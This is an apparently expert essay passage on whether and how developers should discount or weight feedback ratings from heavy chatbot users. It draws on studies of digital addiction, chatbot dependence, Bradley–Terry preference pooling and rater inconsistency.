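Ben could try to correct this himself by using the assistant less, but that is a lot to ask. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses algorithms that learn from engagement. If one kind of item holds a user three times as long as another, the user has to turn down the first kind more than two-thirds of the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by offering the other.

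The objection is stronger if a company infers compulsion from message counts alone, because the company would then overrule Ana as well as Ben. It is weaker if the company relies on users' own later judgements. Anderson and colleagues would also let people choose whether to use a mode trained for long-term well-being, explain why the model disagrees with them, and let them override it. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people. Becker and Murphy's defenders could add that regret the next morning isn't always wiser than enjoyment the night before. That is a fair reason to use later ratings alongside immediate ones rather than in place of them.

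### People who work with the assistant all day

A translator may rate hundreds of answers a week because good translations matter to her work. She resembles Ana, and a cap would discard some of the most informed ratings the company gets. If nine in ten heavy users were like her and all of them rated equally often, nine-tenths of the ratings a cap discarded would come from people whose use is fully deliberate.

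Recommendation systems provide a related counterexample. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) reports that giving more weight to very active users with unusual tastes can both reduce the bias toward popular items and improve performance. Discounting all heavy users would give these users less weight.

A developer can avoid much of the damage from discounting heavy use by applying the discount only where people report regret. If translators say in surveys that they are glad of their long sessions, the developer has no reason to discount their ratings. It could also discount ratings based on taste but not those based on factual accuracy, although this requires sorting conversations by subject and purpose, which some users would find intrusive.

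Weighting ratings by their quality looks simpler than discounting heavy use, but it may not solve the same problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Cai and Li suggest letting their estimate of a user's attentiveness vary with the prompt and the answers, so that a developer can drop careless ratings without dropping the user. Both methods would probably spare the translator. But someone who compulsively seeks reassurance may read every answer closely and reward reassurance every time, and neither method would give those ratings less weight.

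### Isolated users

Some people talk to an assistant for hours because they have few others to talk to. They may notice a change in its manner more than anyone else, yet discounting heavy use gives them less say in that change. Becker and Murphy observe that divorce, unemployment and bereavement can lead people into addiction, and argue that such people would be even unhappier if they couldn't consume what they are addicted to. A lonely user might likewise say they would be unhappier if a company made its assistant colder because of other people's ratings.

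With a cap of 200, someone who gives 1,000 ratings still has 200 times the weight of someone who gives one. The objection would be much more serious if a user's total weight fell as they rated more, so a developer should prevent that.

A better reply, following Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, is to separate how large a person's stake is from which option is better for them. Isolated users may have a very large stake, including in any harm that compulsive use does to them. Their immediate ratings are doubtful evidence of which option is better for them, but that is a reason to get better evidence, not to reduce their weight. A company could ask them again a week later and give the later answer the full weight their immediate ratings would have had.

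This depends on users replying. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and risky for privacy, and want them to be voluntary and minimal. People who are lonely or ashamed of how much they use an assistant may be especially reluctant to answer. When people don't answer, the company still has to decide how much to trust what they clicked at the time.

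## What studies of heavy users have found

A company that gives less weight to heavy use assumes that much of that use is unwanted. Economists have tested this assumption for phones by paying some people to use them less and letting others lock their own apps. Long trials with chatbots are more recent, and most have measured loneliness and attachment rather than whether people regret their use.

### Phone use that people would rather avoid

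For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the final analysis had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

Allcott and colleagues randomly and independently assigned two treatments. People in the bonus group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. People in the limit group could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and most of them couldn't override it immediately. The surveys encouraged them to set limits but didn't require it.

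The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. This is evidence of habit, since using less now made people use less later. Habitual use isn't necessarily unwanted, since it may be what Becker and Murphy call a beneficial addiction.

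The limits are better evidence of unwanted use. They cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although the only benefit of setting them was the restriction itself. About 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the last weeks of the study. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments. If demand is a straight line, the bonus result means that each dollar per hour cuts use by 56/2.5, or about 22.4 minutes a day. The limits at first cut use by 24.3 minutes, as much as a price of about $1.09 an hour would. Habit then magnifies the effect of temptation. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total. In the long run, temptation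 therefore accounts for

$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49}\approx 48 \text{ minutes a day,}$$

or 31% of the 153 minutes.

The 16% effect was measured, while the 31% depends on the model. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as old habits fade, but the effect shrank slightly. On the other hand, Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only part of it, the true share is higher than 31%. Either way, most of the time people spent on some of the most tempting apps on their phones was time they wanted to spend.

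People vary widely around this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (the original paper gives 26%) and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

A company can't identify people who want to use their phones less just by looking for heavy users. Allcott and colleagues combined people's answers about addiction, well-being and ideal use into one index, and found that the treatments improved it about equally for people with above-median and below-median use. The improvement was two to three times as large for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down. Giving feedback less weight based on hours of use would therefore miss many people who want to cut down and penalise many who don't.

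Whether people want to cut back also depends on what they are using. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, the same amount on email, news and maps, and slightly more on music and podcasts. People's preferences may also differ between uses of one assistant.

### ChatGPT's power users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavy use of the chatbot. They used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also surveyed users and ran a trial.

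The researchers selected "power users" by their use of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on even one day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. Someone who only typed to ChatGPT could not qualify, however heavily they used it. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users.

The survey drew 4,076 responses, and the two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but few people in either group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, and people chose whether to answer. Voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so many of its users may never have seen the survey.

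The conversations differed more. Power users of voice set off every classifier more often than the comparison group, and some more than twice as often. Still, most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English almost never set off most classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. Among those active on at least 14 days, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer over time, although they increased for a minority.

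Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

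Participants could use ChatGPT for longer than five minutes. Those in the top tenth by total time socialised less at the end of the month than at the start, and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so these users were heavy only relative to the other participants.

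Participants chose how many minutes to spend, so random assignment doesn't make this link causal. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the difference predates the trial. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but that doesn't correct for events during the month. A break-up in the second week, for example, may lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see friends less. The link is also modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in time account for under 5% of the variation in that change.

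Fang and colleagues found that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment makes the comparison less reliable, because the type of chatbot also affected time spent, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Ten minutes a day is more unusual for a text user than for a voice user, so comparing people who spent equal time means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

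### When liking falls and wanting rises

A user can keep coming back to an assistant they enjoy less and less. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience liking and the drive to seek it again wanting, and in addiction a person can want something without liking it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) ran trials with 3,534 UK adults to test whether this happens with chatbots.

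Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly Meta's Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.28 on this scale.

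In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had only one session. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on scales from 0 to 100. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

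Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change in the gap between them came from people coming to like the cold versions more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and cold versions at any point.

This result is evidence against discounting repeat users. A company that collected one rating from each newcomer would see the 11-point advantage, but ratings from people who had used the model for a month would show more accurately how much people enjoy warmth in the long run. In an ordinary product, ratings also change because unhappy users leave, but here 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end.

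Wanting changed differently over the month. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by asking people each Friday whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose during the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were largest at a dose of about 0.5 and smaller at 1.

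Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions had no detectable benefit for mental health or social life. The two groups of users differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small benefits from warmth. The comparison doesn't show whether talking to either version was better than having no AI, because everyone in it used one.

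Kirk and colleagues also fitted a trend to each person's ratings. For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% came to like the model more but want it less.

The 23% of people whose liking fell while their wanting rose includes users of all versions of the model, warm and cold, and counts tiny changes the same as large ones. Liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two trends were unrelated, we would expect both in about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68). The trial found fewer, so on the whole liking and wanting moved together. The method may also overstate how many people wanted the model more, because it pulls each person's trend toward the average trend, which was upward.

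The comparison between groups is more informative. Warm versions produced this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used them. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, it was one extra person for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version. Warmth therefore seems to make some people's liking and wanting diverge.

These findings do not show that people who choose heavy use are compulsive. Kirk and colleagues assigned the amount of use, at no more than 50 minutes of conversation a week, so participants had no chance to talk all night. Sadness at the end of something is not a failure of self-control either, since people also feel it when a good holiday ends.

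### Work, companionship and time away from AI

Researchers have since studied people who already use AI by choice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants. One randomly chosen group lost access for 14 days and the other for one day. About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity.

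Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported spending more time with people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Time spent working, mood and general well-being didn't change detectably. Using AI for work can therefore harm people's social lives even if they aren't seeking companionship from it.

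The size of this effect didn't depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older accounts. As in the phone experiment, daily use was a poor guide to who would benefit from a break.

Someone who becomes a little lonelier from using an assistant may still want to use it and be glad of its help. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in messages or time. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded the users who valued it most and any who felt unable to stop.

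Companionship is harder to study with a trial, since people who want a companion choose one for themselves. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who used it intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and sustained use went with lower well-being, mainly through less time with other people. The links were weak, however, and the second survey measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so some people might have turned to the app because they had lost friends during the year.

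Other work is more favourable to companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how models respond to users' emotional attachment, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

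Some users describe compulsion in their own words. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a person who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with one chatbot and had become attached to it. Others gave up AI after noticing it was harming them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses Reddit discussions to distinguish escapist role-play, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. The last type suggests that compulsive use isn't confined to companionship. But people post about a habit because it troubles them, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how common compulsion is among heavy users.

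### Telling strong preference from compulsion in one user

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. If people would want to allow themselves more of it, the feature is merely engaging. A company could apply the same test to a heavy user by comparing what they choose during a session with what they choose before or after it.

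| What the company does | Strong preference | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a time limit that starts tomorrow | The user declines it or sets it high | The user sets it well below current use |
| Asks the next day about a long session | The user is glad of it | The user wishes it had been shorter |
| Asks what an hour of access is worth | The answer is similar before and during a session | The answer is much higher during a session |
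| Asks for a second rating a week later | The rating holds up | The rating falls, but the user keeps coming back |

Each test can mislead. In the phone experiment, 89% of the limit group set a binding limit at some point, far more than had a serious problem, so setting one is weak evidence of a problem. How tight the limit is and what the person does on reaching it are more informative. On average, people set limits that would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but they often postponed them, and their use fell by only 22 minutes. Someone who keeps setting tight limits and then postponing them probably has trouble stopping.

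A user who declines a limit may still have a problem. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter, and people who don't foresee a problem won't ask for help with it. Limits also have to be easy to find, since only 5% of participants had been using any app to restrict their phone use before the experiment.

Regret is easy to ask about, but people may exaggerate it if they think they should be embarrassed by their screen time. Asking about particular sessions, rather than screen time in general, would help.

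A company can learn more from what users will pay to restrict their use than from what they will pay for access. A high price for access fits both explanations, since people with a compulsion also pay a lot. But suppose a user expects to earn $20 from a bonus for using an assistant less, yet turns down $25 in cash to get the bonus. The user is giving up $5 for an incentive to cut down, which makes little sense for someone already happy with their use. In the phone experiment, 24% of people said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted that incentive.

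Later ratings can fall just because novelty wears off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually found warm models less engaging but showed no sign of being unable to stop. A lower second rating is therefore evidence of compulsion only if the user also keeps returning and wishes they didn't. Distress at losing access is even weaker evidence, because people who protest a model's withdrawal, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, may simply have liked it very much.

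Combining the tests would help. Suppose 20% of heavy users are compulsive, and 80% of them would set a tight limit, compared with 30% of other heavy users. Then only 40% of the people who set tight limits are compulsive. If regret has the same error rates and the errors are unrelated, 64% of the people who show both signs are compulsive. The other 36% are using the assistant as they want to, and that share would be higher if guilt about screen time leads people both to set limits and to report regret.

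If a company acted on people's answers, it would also change them. If users learned that setting a limit reduced the weight of their ratings, those who cared about the model's behaviour would have a reason not to set one. The company would be safer running these tests on a sample of volunteers, keeping the results separate from individual accounts, and using them to decide which kinds of session should count for less.

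## Whether the number of ratings shows how much a person cares

The case for counting every rating rests on the assumption that people who rate more have more at stake. Even if a company could identify and exclude compulsive use, the number of ratings a person gives would show very little about how strongly they prefer one kind of answer to another, though it would give some information about their stake.

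### Messages sent times the chance of rating

On average, a user's rating count is the number of messages they send times the chance that they rate each one:

$$n = m \times q$$

A user who sends *m* messages and rates a fraction *q* of them gives *mq* ratings. If the choice between two versions of the model makes a difference *d* to each message, the user's stake in that choice is *m*|*d*|. The number of ratings is therefore proportional to the stake only if *q* rises in proportion to |*d*|.

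There is little reason to expect that, since *q* varies with how expressive people are and what they use the assistant for. In features like ChatGPT's comparison mode, *q* also depends on how often the company chooses to show a second answer. Even if strong feelings did make people rate more, differences in use could outweigh that effect. Someone who cares three times as much, and therefore rates three times as often per message, still gives fewer ratings than a person who cares less but sends ten times as many messages.

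Small counts also depend on luck. The developers in the Google logs averaged about 97 messages and rated roughly one in 180. If they had all sent the same number of messages and had the same chance of rating each one, about 58% would still have rated nothing, 31% would have rated once, and 10% more than once. Counting every rating would then give some people at least twice the weight of others by chance.

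### Strength shows up as consistency

In the Bradley–Terry model, strength of preference appears in how consistently a person picks the same side. A user who prefers A by *d* points picks it with probability σ(*d*), so we can work backwards from the share *p* of comparisons in which they pick A:

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who picks the warm answer in 19 of 20 comparisons has a preference of about 2.9 points, and so does someone who picks it in 190 of 200. The longer record makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the preference stronger. Someone who picks the warm answer in 550 of 1,000 comparisons has a preference of only 0.2 points.

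| Preference for A, in points | Chance of picking A | Variance of the choice, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Pooling hides this consistency. Suppose half of the users prefer A to B and B to C by 2 points each, while the other half are indifferent. The pool then prefers A to B, and B to C, 69% of the time. If one person had made all these choices, the formula would predict that they prefer A to C 83% of the time, but the pool does so only 74% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of people who each follow their own. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when it can.

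### Pooled training mutes strong preferences

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone gets some compromise between their preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show which compromise it is in one tractable case. As in the proof about pooled training and lotteries, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights θᵢ. If *x* is the difference in features between two answers, person *i* prefers the first by *x*·θᵢ points. The fitted weights θ̂ must satisfy

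$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(x\cdot\hat\theta)\,x\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(x\cdot\theta_i)\,x\right]$$

Now assume that *x* has a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. A standard identity, Stein's lemma, then turns each side into a vector of weights times the average slope of σ. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is the variance of the choice. So

$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_i\left[v_i\,\theta_i\right],\qquad v_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(x\cdot\theta_i)\left(1-\sigma(x\cdot\theta_i)\right)\right]$$

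Each person's preferences count in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are. On a single pair of answers, the weight is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and about 0.045 for someone who prefers one answer by 3 points, less than a fifth as much. The larger weight gives the indifferent person no extra influence, because it multiplies a gap of zero, but the smaller weight removes much of the influence that a person with strong preferences would otherwise have had.

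Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that training ends up ignoring the people who care most holds for one fixed pair. But their result averages over many pairs, and there these people lose less influence, because even people with very strong preferences see some pairs that barely differ in anything they care about, and their choices on those pairs are unpredictable. A person's pull can be defined as their average weight times the standard deviation of their gaps. It rises from 0.21 when the standard deviation is 1 point to 0.34 at 3 points and 0.39 at 10 points, and it never exceeds 0.40.

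Per-rating weighting also multiplies each person's pull by their rating count. Suppose one person gives 100 ratings with typical gaps of 1 point, and another gives 10 ratings with gaps of 3 points. If the aim is to maximize users' average utility, the second person should have three times the pull of the first. Per-rating weighting gives them about a sixth of it (3.4 against 20.7). Equal voice removes the effect of rating count but still understates the difference in gaps, so the second person would have 1.7 times the pull of the first instead of three times.

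The result assumes that utilities are linear, that everyone's choices are equally random, that everyone sees the same mix of pairs, and that data are unlimited. It also assumes that differences between answers are normally distributed, which real ones aren't, but the muting occurs without that assumption. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% prefer an option by 1 point and 30% oppose it by *M* points. At *M* = 10, the option's average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, yet people still choose it 51% of the time, because a person's chance of choosing it can't fall below zero, however intense their dislike. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the option the higher score, even if everyone rates exactly once.

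Shirali and colleagues give an example in which muting produces blandness. One-third of users love long summaries, one-third love short ones, and one-third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but pooled training ranks medium ones first. Between medium and long, two of the groups prefer medium by 1 point and the third prefers long by 3. Muting shrinks the strong preference enough that the two mild ones together slightly outweigh it. The same happens between medium and short.

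To fix this, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which trains the reward model to predict only which answer people prefer, not how often they prefer it. They prove that this recovers the direction of the average preference if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for every person far above it there is another equally far below. Their 70/30 example isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator would get it wrong too, since a majority still picks the worse option. The method therefore can't handle a small group of users with intense preferences.

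The sign estimator did better than ordinary training in a simulation without guaranteed symmetry. Aouad and colleagues chose 200 personas from a set that other researchers had based on long survey interviews, and had a language model estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs. Ordinary training missed the direction of the average preference by 63 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. The sign estimator missed by 41 degrees, and reduced disagreements with the average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. An error of 41 degrees is still large, and simulated people may differ from one another less than real people do.

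### Why one comparison per person is not enough

The trouble with the 70/30 population goes deeper than the choice of loss function. If each person makes only one comparison, populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical data. Here are three of them:

| Population | Average preference for A | Pick A, one comparison | Pick A twice / B twice, two comparisons | Pick A / B every time, three comparisons |
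|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 25% / 25% | 12.5% / 12.5% |
| About 34% prefer A by 3 points, the rest prefer B by 1 | +0.35 | 50% | 35.5% / 35.5% | 30.5% / 25.9% |
| About 34% prefer B by 3 points, the rest prefer A by 1 | −0.35 | 50% | 35.5% / 35.5% | 25.9% / 30.5% |

If each person made only one comparison, we couldn't tell which of the two populations they came from, even with a million people. With two comparisons each, we could tell that people disagree, but not whether A or B is better on average. We need three comparisons per person to see that A's supporters have the stronger preferences in one population and B's supporters have them in the other.

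Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, solve the general problem. Their starting point is that a person's preference can be written as a sum:

$$d=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here *p*ᵏ is the chance that the person picks A *k* times in a row, so a developer with *r* comparisons from each person can estimate the first *r* terms. If preferences have a known maximum strength, the remaining terms shrink exponentially, so the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

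A more obvious method is to estimate each person's preference separately, cap it at the maximum possible strength and average the results. This needs many more repeats because the cap biases the estimates. The number grows with 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it. Aiyer and Shao describe another method, which draws a random, usually small, number of repeats for each person and scales up the later terms to compensate. The average number of repeats stays constant as Δ shrinks, and was between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations, although a few people have to answer many times.

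These repeats have to be judgements of the same pair by the same person on the same task. If a heavy user rates a thousand different answers, each rating is a single comparison, and combining them requires some model of the person's lasting tastes. The proof also requires each repeat to be independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again may remember their last choice. Ordinary data fall far short of these conditions. Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

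Some of the benefit may be available with fewer ratings per person. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each comparison to just one other by the same person allows a first correction to pooled training. Developers could also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average preference even when each anonymous person chooses only once. Echenique and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on choices between payments at different dates. People rating a chatbot's answers may respond slowly just because an answer is long, so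 a developer would have to allow for reading time.

Repeated ratings are therefore useful as measurements, even if they don't give a person extra votes. After 20 comparisons, a developer can estimate a one-point preference with a standard error of about half a point, and after 1,000 the error falls to 0.07. The developer can estimate each person's preference first and then average the estimates, which uses the extra precision but still gives each person equal weight. In the 70/30 population, averaging preferences this way would correctly reject the option, whereas averaging choices accepts it. A company that wanted such measurements would do better to ask a random sample of users for a few repeats each than to rely on the users who rate most.

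### How far pooled training falls short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility pooled training can lose. They give each answer a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and let a number β set how sharply choices respond to utility, so that a person picks *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

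$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 39% of the possible average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't improve the limit for either method, because neither takes into account which comparisons came from the same person.

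RLHF's losses can be much larger when developers keep the model close to its starting point, as they do in real training. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most comparisons in the data involve *c*, but the starting model almost never writes *c*, so the choice is in practice between *a* and *b*. Most people like *a* a little and *b* not at all, while a tiny minority loves *b*. The majority nearly always picks *c* over both *a* and *b*, so the minority's votes can decide which of the two does better against *c*. The reward model then scores *b* higher, although *a* is far better on average. In cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with β.

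*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this version is roughly proportional to β times a measure of the mismatch. If there is no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

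The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Haghtalab co-wrote both, and Gölz and colleagues explicitly left open the case without mismatch. Neither paper removes the loss that comes from having one comparison per person. The reply matters for a company that collects ratings on its current model's answers and continues training from that model, since the mismatch should be small. If the company reuses ratings of an older model's answers, the mismatch may return.

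Both papers describe worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real comparisons of chatbot answers to estimate a 26% loss of attainable welfare. Their measure is different, but the estimate suggests that typical losses are smaller. Small changes in the data can still affect how answers are ranked. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups of users, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers ranks first after pooled training, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

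### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Averaging preferences across people requires a common unit, and choices don't provide one. Suppose a person whose utility gap between A and B is *u* picks A with probability σ(*u*/*s*), where *s* measures how random their choices are. We can infer only the ratio *u*/*s* from their choices. Someone with *u* = 3 and *s* = 3 picks A with the same probability as someone with *u* = 1 and *s* = 1, so we can't tell them apart no matter how many times they repeat the choice.

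The methods above avoid this problem by assumption. Aiyer and Shao assume that *s* is known and the same for everyone, and Echenique and colleagues assume a common decision threshold, which is equivalent for choices. They also explain why such an assumption is necessary. Arrow's impossibility theorem treats utilities as rankings that we can't compare between people, and d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that averaging utilities is possible if we allow some comparability.

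Assuming the same *s* for everyone is convenient but doubtful. A professional translator may pick the better translation 95% of the time because she can easily tell the difference, while a student who needs the translation just as badly picks it 70% of the time. The formula would rate her preference about 3.5 times as strong as the student's. Someone might also choose British spelling every time because the difference is obvious, yet hardly care about it. Asking people to trade one issue off against another, as quadratic voting does, avoids mistaking an easy choice for an important one, but comparing people still requires an assumption, such as equal budgets.

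### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have preferences to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues checked whether the same person gives similar content similar scores. They used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both use scales from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar items that one person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were.

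The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so people should have scored them differently. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of people's scores still differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

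In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 showed no real preference. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One of them scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to ratings in general.

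Inconsistency can also shift the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the participants gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap in scores may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such inconsistent people would produce a better model. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen people in advance and has to ask some questions twice.

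PRISM provides weak evidence that people who supply more data are more consistent. The typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, but when all pairs were pooled, only 20% were inconsistent. If at least half of the participants had a rate of 56% or more, the average rate per person was at least 28%, which is higher than the pooled rate, so people with many similar pairs must have been more consistent than people with few. But PRISM participants had to give scores, while users of a product can ignore a reply to "Hello", which probably removes some of the least meaningful ratings.

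Random clicking does little harm, since the Bradley–Terry model treats it as indifference. People who follow a superficial cue are a bigger problem. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would look highly consistent, and per-rating weighting would count a thousand such clicks as a thousand votes for length.

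## What changes in a trained model when the weights change

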